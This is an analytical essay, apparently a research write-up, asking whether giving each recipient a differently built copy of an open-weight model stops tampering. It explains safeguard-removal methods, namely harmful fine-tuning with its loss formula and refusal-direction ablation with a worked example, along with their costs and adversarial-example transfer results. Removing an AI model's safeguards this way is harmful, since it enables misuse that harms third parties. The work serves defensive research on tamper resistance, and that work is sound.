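# Why general tampering methods may defeat per-recipient variants of open-weight models

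## How do individualized copies stop a software attack from spreading?

A trained AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that computes with them. A large language model has billions of weights. Training sets these weights, which determine the model's output for a given input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the running model. Others release the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Users can run and change an open-weight model on their own machines without the developer's knowledge.

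Developers often try to build safeguards into an open-weight model before release. A safeguard is a property of the weights that should prevent misuse, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests or a lack of dangerous knowledge. Tampering means changing the weights, or the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer (its activations), so that a safeguard stops working. Anyone who has the weights can attempt this. Because every holder has the same file, a change that one person finds also works for everyone else.

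A developer could give each recipient a variant, an individualized copy of the model that behaves like the other copies but differs internally. A tool that breaks one variant might then fail on the rest. Researchers have worked on the equivalent for ordinary programs since the early 1990s, and their results show fairly precisely what such a scheme can stop.

### Break once, run everywhere

A break-once-run-everywhere attack takes a lot of work to find but almost none to repeat on every identical copy. *Passive and active software objects containing bore resistant watermarking* (Venkatesan and Yacobi, 2004), a Microsoft patent filed in 1999, used the term for a weakness in copy protection. In the schemes then under discussion, a publisher would hide one mark in a song or film, and a player that detected the mark would play the file only with a license. A pirate who found and removed the mark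 had a file that played anywhere, and so did everyone who downloaded it.

Suppose finding the break takes *F* hours of expert work, applying it to one more copy takes *m* hours, and *N* copies are in circulation. If the copies are identical, the attackers spend *F* + *N*·*m* hours in total, and *m* is close to zero. If every copy needs its own search, they spend *N*·*F* hours. With *F* at 500 hours and *N* at 10,000, individualizing the copies raises the work per copy from about three minutes to 500 hours.

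The patent's remedy was to embed the mark *n* times, at places given by *n* secret keys, and to give each computer only one of the keys. A pirate who extracts the key from one machine can then defeat the protection on about 1/*n* of all machines. Because the machines are not labeled by key, a pirate who breaks into more of them will often find keys already extracted. The inventors estimated that defeating the protection on every machine would take 10 to 100 times *n* break-ins.

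Individualized copies do not prevent the first break. *Proteus* (Anckaert, Jakubowski and Venkatesan, 2006), a paper from Ghent University and Microsoft Research, argues that if attackers will get through in the end, the remaining defense is to keep the damage local by giving every user a different copy.

### The same program, written differently

Software diversity is the automated production of such copies. Anckaert, Jakubowski and colleagues (2007) formalized it in *Run-Time Randomization to Mitigate Tampering* using a diversifier *D*, which takes code *c* and a number *i* and outputs new code *D*(*c*, *i*). Every output must have the same function as *c*, and outputs for different numbers should differ as text. The number identifies the copy, so a software maker who stores it can rebuild a customer's copy later, for instance to prepare a compatible update.

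Many such changes are possible because a program can do the same job in many ways. For example, its position in memory can vary. Common operating systems include address space layout randomization, which loads a program's code and data at random starting addresses. A compiler can also change the code's structure by shuffling blocks of instructions and adding jumps so that they still run in the right order, or by merging one function into another.

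Many different instruction sequences can perform the same operation. In *The Superdiversifier*, Jacob, Jakubowski and colleagues took a sequence of three instructions that swaps the contents of two registers (storage cells in the processor) and searched for every sequence of up to five instructions with the same effect. They allowed only four kinds of instruction and ignored side effects on the processor's status flags. Of some 8.3 million candidates, 2,426 had the same effect. Their program tested each candidate on random inputs, then used a logic solver to check that those that passed were equivalent to the original.

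These choices multiply over a whole program. In one benchmark program, Anckaert and colleagues counted 83,759 blocks that their tool could independently split or leave alone, which gives about 10^25,214 possible versions from a single type of change. But they noted that a large number of versions doesn't guarantee much protection. A tool that can choose whether to insert an idle instruction before each of *n* instructions can produce 2^*n* versions, and an attacker can usually get around all of them with little effort. To stop an attack from spreading, the copies have to differ in something it needs.

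### A patch that misses

For example, a toy program might open a document only for users with a valid license number. Each of its instructions occupies one numbered position in the file. Copy B has one extra instruction, which does nothing.

| Position | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read the license number | read the license number |
| 2 | compare it with the valid numbers | compare it with the valid numbers |
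| 3 | stop if there was no match | do nothing |
| 4 | open the document | stop if there was no match |
| 5 | end | open the document |
| 6 | | end |

The two copies are indistinguishable to a user. Suppose an attacker studies copy A, finds the stop instruction at position 3, and publishes a patch that writes "do nothing" there. On copy A, the patch lets everybody open the document. On copy B, it replaces one idle instruction with another and leaves the stop at position 4 in place, so an unlicensed user still can't open the document.

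The patch contains only a position and a value, with no information about licenses. It worked on copy A because the attacker had already figured out what to change there. It would work on other copies only if copies that behave the same also have the same code. Diversity makes the code differ between copies without changing what the program does.

In a code-reuse attack, a serious kind of attack, an intruder takes over a program by stringing together fragments of the program's own code, and so has to know where the fragments are. Homescu, Jackson and colleagues (2015) observed in *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity* that these attacks also depend on the targets running identical software. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) tried two published tools that generate such attacks. The attacks built for the original program failed on diversified copies, and the strongest setting of the researchers'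 diversifier removed up to 99.95 percent of the original fragments.

This is good evidence about whether a finished attack on one copy works on another, but it doesn't show how an attacker would fare starting afresh on a diversified copy, because the tools never analyzed one.

### From intruders to owners

The idea of protecting programs this way goes back to the early 1990s, and Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley gave an early working demonstration in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997). They compared computers to a biological population, which is vulnerable to a single disease when it has little genetic variety. Computers were far more alike than they needed to be, so an attack script written on one machine was likely to work on thousands. The researchers advised randomizing whatever the programming language leaves unspecified. The simplest method they listed was inserting idle instructions,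 as in the toy example.

The researchers modified a compiler to add between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding to the larger blocks of working memory that a function reserves. They tested it on a real attack against the Linux printing program. The attack was a buffer overflow, in which an overlong input spills into neighboring memory and overwrites the address where the program will continue. The attacker must know the distance from the input to that address, and the attack failed because the padding changed it. The padding had a negligible effect on the speed of the two programs they timed. However, they tested only one attack, and the padding could take only eight values, so an attacker who keeps trying has a decent chance of succeeding.

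Forrest and colleagues had in mind an intruder attacking somebody else's computer, while the Ghent and Microsoft group dealt with an owner who can stop the program at any instruction and wants to remove a license check or cheat in a game. Randomization that the operating system adds when a program loads is of little use against an owner, who can usually switch it off, so the variation has to be built into the program itself. In Proteus, the group translated a program into an invented instruction set and shipped it with a matching interpreter, so that two customers' copies need not share a machine language. This slowed the program considerably, and the group advised against the technique wherever speed matters. Their 2007 paper describes another approach, in which every customer gets the same file. The program contains differently written duplicates of some of its parts and picks among them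 more or less at random as it runs.

In the 2007 paper, tampering is a cycle in which the tamperer finds the source of the unwanted behavior, changes it, tests whether the program now behaves as desired, and starts over if it doesn't. Each round takes human time, and individualized copies are supposed to make the tamperer repeat the cycle for every copy.

A later project led from Ghent added variation over time. In *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection*, Abrath, Coppens and colleagues (2020) let a server replace pieces of a program while it runs. They reasoned that attackers' custom scripts work well only as long as the software stays the same. This method requires a program that is always online, such as a video streaming app. An open-weight model runs without contacting its developer, and its owner can keep the same version forever. Developers of these models therefore cannot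 rely on a server to renew them, and any variation has to be in the copy when the recipient gets it.

*SoK*, a 2014 survey of the field by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, is stricter about timing than the Ghent and Microsoft group. It says that programs must be diversified before distribution to protect against tampering, since users can disable a diversification process that runs on their own machines. The developer therefore has to produce and deliver a separate copy for each user, which turned out to be manageable. Programs diversified before distribution typically ran 1 to 11 percent slower, and developers could cut the time needed to produce each additional copy by up to 92 percent by reusing work between copies.

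The survey found weaker evidence for security than for speed. Most papers measured speed carefully, but for security they gave verbal arguments, calculated the number of possible versions, or showed that some existing attack stopped working. Few measured how much extra work an attacker would have. The number of versions tends to overstate the protection, because two copies can differ in many details and still be vulnerable to the same attack.

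### What diversity leaves open

Diversity must preserve what a program does, so an attack that relies only on that behavior will work on every copy. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz make this point about attacks on faulty program logic. For example, a password check that accepts an empty password will accept it in all 10^25,214 versions.

Many programs protected against tampering computed checksums over their own code while running, to detect changes. Anckaert and colleagues reported in 2007 that other researchers had then devised a generic attack on such schemes, with versions for two processor families. Placing the checksums differently in each copy would not have stopped this attack, because every copy would still have had to read its own code. Forrest and colleagues similarly expected that reordering code would have little effect on most file-infecting viruses, though they did not test this.

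The other gap is that an attacker can read the copy at hand before acting. In 2013 Snow and colleagues demonstrated an attack that first finds how the running target's code is laid out and then assembles itself to fit. According to the survey by Larsen and colleagues, it defeated fine-grained code diversification. The same method works on the toy program. If the attacker replaces "write at position 3" with "find the instruction that stops the program after a failed comparison, and blank it", copies A and B both open the document, and so will a copy C made later.

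Snow and colleagues attacked from outside and needed a separate bug to read the target's memory. A person who has downloaded a model's weights needs no such bug, because they can already read every number in the file. This difference matters a good deal when applying the software results to open-weight models, because every security evaluation in the survey assumes that the effects of diversification stay hidden from the attacker.

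The Ghent and Microsoft group thought diversity could work against attackers who own a copy of the program because reading a program well enough to change it is slow, skilled work. They expected that, with good diversity, an attacker would have to do this work by hand for each copy. They did not expect it to be easy to automate. For instance, finding all the disguised duplicates of a check inside a program is undecidable in general, which means that no procedure can do it reliably for every program. They conceded that diversity does not help against someone who only wants to learn how a feature works, since that person needs to inspect only one copy.

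Adapting a known attack to each new copy adds a cost, *r*, to the earlier arithmetic, so the attackers' total cost becomes *F* + *N*·*r*. If *r* is nearly as large as *F*, individualized copies work as intended. If a computer can do the adapting, *r* falls to the cost of some machine time, and the attack is again cheap to use on every copy, even though no two copies are alike.

Tampering with a model usually seems easy to repeat on each variant. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the behavior that the safeguard should prevent, and refusal-direction ablation removes from the model's computation a direction in its activations that separates the requests it refuses from those it answers. Both are general procedures that take any copy of a model and compute the change that copy needs, so neither depends on a fixed position that could differ between copies. This leaves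 the question of whether two variants can behave alike and still differ in something that such a procedure cannot recompute from the weights.

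## Which parts of a tampering method depend on the particular weights?

Harmful fine-tuning and refusal-direction ablation are recipes, which are general procedures for tampering with any copy of a model. An artifact is the product of running a recipe on one copy, such as a list of changes to its weights. In the toy program, the recipe was "find the instruction that stops the program after a failed comparison, and blank it", and the artifact was "write 'do nothing' at position 3".

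A tampering run starts with some examples, an objective (a number to minimize or maximize) and general code for computing with models. None of these depends on a particular copy, so the attacker can reuse them on any number of copies. The code takes measurements on the copy being attacked and computes the artifact from them. The measurements and the artifact are specific to that copy, but the computer produces them anew on each run, so the attacker loses little if an old artifact is useless on a new copy.

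Research software already treats the model as an input. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for measuring how well open-weight models withstand tampering. A researcher gives the toolkit a model and a list of attacks, and it runs the attacks and scores the results.

### Following a gradient

In harmful fine-tuning, each training example pairs a request with the answer the attacker wants, both in ordinary language. Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model still is from giving those answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the task as finding the weight change Δ that minimizes

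*L*(Δ) = −Σ log *p*(answer | request; θ + Δ),

where θ stands for the weights of the copy at hand, *p* is the probability that the changed model gives the wanted answer, and the sum runs over all the examples. An answer with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7.

The computer lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The computer calculates the gradient mechanically, by applying the rules of calculus backward through the model's operations. Developers use the same calculation to train the model originally.

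If two variants have the same architecture, only θ differs in the formula, so their gradients and final values of Δ will differ too. But the attacker doesn't need to know how the variants differ, or where the safeguard is among billions of weights. With the toy program, a person had to read the code to find the stop instruction. In fine-tuning, the gradient calculation replaces that reading, which is the main reason to doubt that the software results carry over to models.

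Qi and colleagues published one of the first demonstrations in October 2023, and several other groups described similar attacks that year. They used the same ten harmful examples to train a version of Meta's Llama-2, which is open-weight, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only by uploading examples to OpenAI. The share of harmful test requests that got a response with the worst possible rating rose from 0.3 to 50.0 percent for Llama-2, and from 1.8 to 88.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The OpenAI job cost less than $0.20, and the Llama-2 run needed only five updates of the weights.

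The GPT-3.5 Turbo result is more informative here, even though the model isn't open-weight, because the researchers never saw its weights. They supplied text, and OpenAI's computers calculated the gradients. An attacker can therefore prepare everything they contribute to harmful fine-tuning before they have any access to the copy.

The examples don't have to describe the safeguard either. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no toxic content that trained the models to put obedience first, and both models then complied with most of the harmful test requests. Even ordinary, harmless training data weakened both models' safeguards, though much less. Both models date from 2023 and GPT-4 did the scoring, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that the same small set of texts worked on models from two companies.

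### Removing a direction

While a language model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses.

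Refusal-direction ablation estimates this direction by running the copy on dangerous and harmless requests, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting one average from the other. It then removes the part of every activation that lies along that direction, which erases the signal that would have led to a refusal. An equivalent edit to the weights makes the change permanent.

Suppose, for illustration, that two variants have only two activations each, with these averages:

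| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | (4, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Harmless requests | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Difference | (3, 0) | (0, 4) |

In copy A, only the first number distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. If an attacker sets it to zero for every request, the difference disappears and copy A stops refusing. The same edit doesn't help on copy B, where the second number is still 5 for dangerous requests and 1 for harmless ones. But if the attacker runs the recipe again on copy B, the subtraction gives (0, 4), and the recipe removes the second number instead. The attacker doesn't need to study copy B to do this. In a real model the direction usually combines a great many activations, but the method works the same way. For copies that differ only in the order of their internal numbers, the recomputed direction provably works just as well.

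The research began in 2023 with experiments on a single Llama-2 chat model. By 2024, Arditi and colleagues had tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (weights). They computed a separate direction for each model. Removing it reduced refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

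This recipe uses harmful requests but, unlike fine-tuning, needs no harmful answers and no training. Because it skips training, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes it as requiring less computation. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. Most of the models' scores on general tests barely changed, though accuracy on a test of truthfulness consistently fell.

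They chose the direction using rules of thumb and could not say whether it represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger", but an attacker can use it without knowing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later reported distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Some newer methods optimize an edit to the weights directly, without assuming that a refusal direction exists. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares one of these with direction-based methods. A developer who managed to hide the refusal direction differently in each copy would therefore obstruct direction-based methods but might not obstruct the others.

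### What one more copy costs

Let *D* be the work of developing a method (replacing *F* in the software arithmetic), *r* the work of running it on one copy, and *N* the number of copies that attackers want to tamper with. The example below uses the invented values *D* = 1,000 hours, *r* = 2 hours and *N* = 100.

| Situation | Total work | Illustrative hours |
|---|---|---|
| All copies are identical | about *D* | 1,000 |
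| Diversity works fully | *N*·*D* | 100,000 |
| Copies differ, but the attackers have a recipe | *D* + *N*·*r* | 1,200 |

Some software comes close to the middle row. Stewart (2013), in *Algorithmic Diversity for Software Security*, inserted idle instructions into programs and reported that a code-reuse attack developed on one variant had a minimal chance of working on another. An attacker who can reuse only finished attacks has to start over on each variant.

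Dividing the recipe's total by the total under full diversity gives the share of the intended protection that the developer actually gets:

(*D* + *N*·*r*) / (*N*·*D*) = 1/*N* + *r*/*D*.

With the illustrative numbers, this is 1.2 percent. As the number of copies grows, 1/*N* shrinks toward zero and only *r*/*D* remains, here 0.2 percent. If each run took 20 hours instead of 2, the total would rise to 3,000 hours, still only 3 percent of the hours attackers would need under full diversity. At 500 hours a run, the total would be 51,000 hours, and individualizing the copies would begin to look worthwhile.

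Most real costs are easy to assign to *D* or *r*. Collecting harmful examples belongs in *D*, since the same text serves for every copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider it unclear whether obtaining such data is a meaningful bottleneck. Even if it is, giving every recipient a different copy would not make attackers collect the data twice. Researchers have already done much of the work counted in *D* and published the results, so a newcomer's total cost may be little more than *N*·*r*.

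The cost *r* covers more than a single run, because settings that work well on one model may work badly on another. In their main tests, Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a search of 40 trials for each pairing of an attack with a model. Young ran searches of 100 trials, and a single graphics processor was enough for each of the models with 22 to 32 billion parameters. When Young repeated ten searches on smaller models with different random numbers, the share of harmful requests that the edited models still refused shifted by a median of 9.4 percentage points. An attacker might therefore want to run a search several times and keep the best result, but nearly all of the extra cost is machine time.

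Defenses can raise *r*, though perhaps not by much. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At $50 a copy, tampering with a hundred variants would cost $5,000.

Recipes do depend on a model's architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of its layers. Young notes that direction-based edits are incomplete on four of the eight larger models in the study because of how these models rescale some of their internal outputs. A correction to one of the methods lowered refusal on all four, but it also greatly reduced the abilities of one of them. An attacker needs to work out such a correction only once per architecture, so the work counts toward *D*. Variants of one model would normally share an architecture so that all recipients could run them with the same software.

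Modified models that have already been published provide a rough check on these estimates. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveys models on a large hosting site whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. One producer used an automated tool to cover 72 families of base models in 79 days. Before that tool appeared, producers published about 89 such models a month, and afterward they published about 338 a month. These counts don't show how thoroughly each model lost its safeguards, and success varies between models. Still, the 72 families probably differ from one another far more than variants of a single model would.

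### When one tampered copy is enough

The arithmetic so far assumes that attackers need to tamper with all *N* copies. That is reasonable for an intruder, who must deal with whatever program each target computer runs, but someone who wants a model without safeguards can use anybody's copy. If one recipient tampers with a variant and uploads the result, everyone else can download it. Then *N* is 1, so the illustrative attack takes 1,002 hours however many variants the developer produced, and it would still take about 1,000 hours if diversity worked fully.

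This problem arose long ago with copy protection for music and films. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues argued that some users, possibly experts, will overcome any protection on a widely distributed work, and that the unprotected version will then spread to other users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards. They don't need that skill if someone else shares a copy with the safeguards already removed.

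People already share tampered models on a large scale. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed versions of such models, which run more easily on home computers. A mostly separate group of people makes the compressed versions, which stay available if the original disappears. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 modified models on the same site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. One model accounts for some 20 million of those downloads, and the number of downloads isn't the number of users.

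Per-recipient variants could still matter where people don't share model files, such as when a company gives a model only to a few dozen vetted laboratories or when an attacker distrusts files from strangers. Variants might also help a developer find out who leaked a copy. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks in the weights that can identify a single instance of a model, but say that making them both robust and hard to notice remains difficult. Such tracing may deter recipients from sharing, but it doesn't make tampering harder.

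### A test for diversity

Against attackers who have to tamper with their own variants, a form of diversity helps only if it raises *r* toward *D*, and the number of variants is a poor guide to whether it does. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) describes a simulation in which an attacker could exploit two vulnerabilities in each type of software. Using up to ten different implementations did not significantly improve security, because they had at most two vulnerabilities among them, and the attacker could exploit both. Diversity began to help only once there were some vulnerabilities the attacker could not exploit. The equivalent for models would be a variant on which the recipe fails.

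If a recipe fails on the variants, the differences between them may not be the reason. Suppose a developer changes all the variants in a way that defeats today's recipes, and a researcher then finds one adjustment that works on every variant. The change has raised *D* once and left *r* about the same. That may be worth having, but the developer could have made the same change to a single model and given everyone identical copies.

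Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning laborious enough. Per-recipient variants would add to this if a person had to redo much of the attack's development for each copy. For that, the variants would have to differ in something that the attacker's code cannot work out automatically from the weights.

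## When have different copies of a model stopped an attack?

Researchers have built individualized copies of AI models so that an attack on one copy largely fails on the others. The models were classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the attacks altered the input rather than the weights. These experiments are the strongest evidence so far for per-recipient variants, but their relevance depends on how closely such attacks resemble tampering.

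An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a classifier err. For instance, an attacker might change a picture of a stop sign so little that a person still sees a stop sign, while the classifier reports a speed limit. For a picture *x* and a classifier with weights θ, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that

class(*x* + δ; θ) ≠ class(*x*; θ).

Many attacks find δ with the same kind of gradient calculation as fine-tuning, but they adjust the picture instead of the weights.

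The altered picture is an artifact that works on every identical copy. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) notes that it can also fool other classifiers, even ones with a different architecture or different training data. Attackers can therefore prepare a picture on one model and use it against another. *Sitatapatra* (2019) gives the example of a security camera in a bank vault. An attacker can't experiment on that camera, but may be able to buy a cheap home camera with the same classifier and prepare the attack on it. The paper's remedy was to build secret keys into the models, so that a picture prepared on one would fail on another.

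### Different copies for different buyers

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023; first posted in 2021) studies a seller who supplies a classifier to many buyers, one of whom wants to attack another. For example, the malicious buyer might alter a road sign until it fools their own car, then put the sign where another buyer will drive past. The search could take 10,000 tries, far more than the attacker could make on somebody else's car. Buyers can submit pictures to their own copy and see the category it assigns, but they can't read its weights, which stay on the seller's server or inside tamper-resistant hardware.

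The seller could train every copy separately with different random choices, but each copy would need a full training run. In *What's in the box?!*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) trained a set of models together so that the models would share few weaknesses. The computation needed for joint training grows with the square of the number of models, and they stopped at six. Zhang and colleagues wanted a method that could serve many buyers, so they trained one model and rewrote it for each buyer.

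Their most effective method adds a small component to the trained model. The add-on contains secret random patterns for each category, different in every copy, and scores each category by how closely the picture fits its patterns. Buyer *i*'s copy then computes

*M*ᵢ(*x*) = *M*(*x*) + *R*ᵢ(*x*),

rescaled so that the scores sum to 1. *M* is the original model, which all buyers share, and *R*ᵢ is the add-on. On ordinary pictures the original model is usually so confident that the add-on doesn't change the answer. But the add-on's scores respond very steeply to small changes in the picture. An attacker's search follows whatever lowers the correct category's score fastest, so it mostly ends up exploiting the add-on.

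The following invented numbers show how much each part of a copy favors "stop" over the next category. The attacker has searched on copy A.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Add-on | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total for the unaltered sign | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Effect of the alteration on the original model | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Effect of the alteration on the add-on | −0.9 | 0 |
| Total for the altered sign | −0.1 | 0.6 |

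Copy A now misclassifies the altered sign, but copy B still classifies it as a stop sign because most of the alteration targeted patterns that copy B doesn't have.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on pictures of 43 kinds of German traffic sign and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories of animals and vehicles. They used three attacks that rely only on the category a copy outputs. According to the paper's abstract, 6.5 percent of successful traffic-sign attacks using one of these, HopSkipJump, also worked on a separately trained copy, compared with 0.5 percent when both copies were rewritten versions. The detailed results give 7.0 percent instead of 6.5. All figures in the table are percentages.

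| Pictures | Attack | Works on another copy, trained separately | Works on another copy, rewritten | Works on the attacker's own rewritten copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Boundary attack | 5.4 | 0.7 | 79.5 |
| Traffic signs | HopSkipJump | 7.0 | 0.5 | 96.4 |
| Traffic signs | GeoDA | 7.8 | 8.4 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary attack | 5.5 | 3.7 | 59.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 5.8 | 2.5 | 97.5 |
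| CIFAR-10 | GeoDA | 27.0 | 9.2 | 94.8 |

Rewriting did better than separate training in five of the six cases. A separately trained copy took about an hour of computing and 78 megabytes of storage, while a rewritten one needed no training and 2 kilobytes. Accuracy fell from 95.8 to 95.3 percent on traffic signs and from 96.3 to 94.5 percent on CIFAR-10. The protection weakens when buyers pool their copies, although Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) held the success rate of such attacks to about 15 percent in *Adaptive Attractors*.

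The other two rewriting methods did worse than separate training in nearly every test. One of them mixes each category's score with the score of a randomly chosen partner category. With 43 categories, this method can produce about 6 × 10^52 different copies, yet 19.8 percent of HopSkipJump attacks on traffic signs still carried over from one copy to another.

### A new version after each leak

Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, considered a company that runs a classifier on its own servers. An attacker steals the weights, and the company notices and switches to a new version. The attacker uses full access to the stolen version to prepare adversarial examples, then tries them on the replacement.

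To make each replacement, the researchers added "hidden data" to the original training data. They chose a point in the space of the original model's activations, away from where the real pictures lie, and generated artificial pictures whose activations fall near that point. They labeled these pictures with the category they wanted to protect and trained a new model from scratch on the combined data. The choice of point affects how the boundaries between categories move. The researchers trained 50 candidates, attacked them using all the versions leaked so far, and deployed the one that resisted best.

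They tried this on three tasks, building a sequence of eight versions for each. The transfer rate is the share of attacks that worked on one leaked version and also worked on another, averaged over the sequence.

| Task | Categories | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 19% |
| Diagnosing skin lesions | 7 | 13% |
| Recognizing faces | 1,283 | 2% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than a percentage point on two tasks and rose on the skin lesion task, where the artificial pictures may have made up for scarce training data.

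An attacker who has stolen several versions of a model can look for pictures that fool all of them. On CIFAR-10, such attacks succeeded 7 percent of the time against the second version, 35 percent against the fourth and 75 percent against the eighth. Adding a filter for inputs built on leaked versions cut the success rate against the eighth to 22.5 percent.

Ding and colleagues compared their method with four others: changing the model's starting weights, changing the order of the training data, training a set of models jointly, and adding hidden pictures chosen at random. Their method resisted attacks best. With randomly chosen hidden pictures, 99.9 percent of attacks on the eighth version succeeded without the filter, and 56 percent succeeded with it.

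Ding and colleagues also found that changing only the random choices in training gives little protection, whereas Zhang and colleagues' separately trained copies already blocked most attacks. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues' attackers saw only the reported category and looked for the smallest change that would fool their own copy, while Ding and colleagues' could read the weights and make larger changes. A low transfer rate can therefore result from a weak attack as well as from differences between the copies.

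The method also takes a lot of compute. Ding and colleagues could not test it on large image collections because it required training so many candidates. For a language model with billions of weights, even one full training run per recipient would be infeasible for most developers.

### Gmail's private copy

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested the idea on Gmail, which relied partly on a classifier to identify an attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the same classifier, including its weights. The researchers could fool the classifier in 90 percent of cases by altering a few bytes of a file. With Gmail's permission, they got a malicious file past the scanners and into their own account.

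Nasr and colleagues then tested whether Gmail could protect itself by running a private copy of the classifier that differs from the public one. Retraining the classifier with different random choices cut the attack's success rate from 90 to 35 percent. But an attacker who trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them regained most of the lost success. A stronger defense scrambles part of the file with a secret key before the classifier sees it. An attacker with hundreds of substitutes beat this defense only 20 percent of the time, even when altering several times as many bytes. Google has added the defense to Gmail. They add that an attacker with full access to the defended model could still succeed.

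Other recent results vary widely. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports altered images that make a guard model, which screens content for another system, reject harmless material. The images worked in 76 to 86 percent of cases on the model they were made for and in under 4 percent on the others. But those guard models process images with different components, and variants of a single model would be much more alike. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) found signs that attacks transfer better between more similar classifiers, and *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports the same pattern for prompts that make language models ignore their safeguards. In tests on voting systems, *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) found no model that resisted every transferred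 attack. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes counting how many distinct attacks are needed to compromise a whole pool of models, since models that look diverse may share weaknesses.

### Someone else's copy and one's own

Suppose an attacker uses their own car's copy of a model to search for a way to alter a road sign, and 1,000 other cars drive past the altered sign. At the HopSkipJump rates for traffic signs, all 1,000 would misread it if their copies were identical to the attacker's, about 70 would if the seller had trained the copies separately, and about 5 would if the seller had rewritten them. If the attacker could run the search on each rewritten copy and make a separate sign for each car, about 964 would misread their sign.

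A person tampering with an open-weight model is in this second position. The copy they want to change is the one they hold.

| | Malicious buyer | Thief of a leaked version | Tamperer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Another buyer's copy | The company's next version | Their own copy |
| Weights they can read | None | Those of leaked versions | All of the target's |
| Tries on the target | One or a few | Finished attacks only | Unlimited |
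| Can change the target's weights | No | No | Yes |

Both defenses depend on the attacker not having the copy they want to attack. In Ding and colleagues' scheme, the company abandons a version once someone obtains its weights, because attacks on that version then work. The developer of an open-weight model can't meet this condition, because it gives the weights to every recipient.

Zhang and colleagues' scheme also works only if the weights stay hidden from the buyer. Each copy adds the scores from its add-on, a separate component, to those from the original model. A buyer who could read and edit the copy could delete the add-on, leaving the original model that every other buyer also has. Gmail's key has the same limitation. It protects a copy that Google runs itself, but a recipient running such a copy would need the key or something that does the same job.

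Developers can make attack artifacts copy-specific, and this carries over to open-weight models. In the experiments, which used altered inputs to fairly small image classifiers, most finished attacks on one network failed on another that did the same job about equally well. How well tampering artifacts transfer between copies has to be measured separately.

A low transfer rate means that an artifact made for one copy rarely works on another. It doesn't show that an attack is harder to carry out on a copy the attacker holds, because it doesn't measure *r*, the work of running a known recipe on one more copy in the earlier arithmetic. The closest evidence is the success rate on the attacker's own copy. For HopSkipJump on traffic signs, that rate was 99.0 percent without the add-on and 96.4 percent with it.

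The boundary attack is a partial exception. On CIFAR-10, the add-on lowered its success rate on the attacker's own copy from 96.8 percent to 59.1 percent. But an attacker could switch to HopSkipJump, which still succeeded 97.5 percent of the time. The drop in the boundary attack's success also did not depend on the copies being different, since the same add-on in every copy would have hindered it just as much.

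## Does a different internal layout for each copy stop the recipe?

The developer of an open-weight model can't hide a copy's weights from the recipient, but can choose which weights to send. Many different sets of weights make a model give exactly the same outputs, and a function-preserving change turns one of these sets into another. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey such changes. A change *g* of the weights θ of a network *f* preserves the function if

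*f*(*g*·θ, *x*) = *f*(θ, *x*) for every input *x*.

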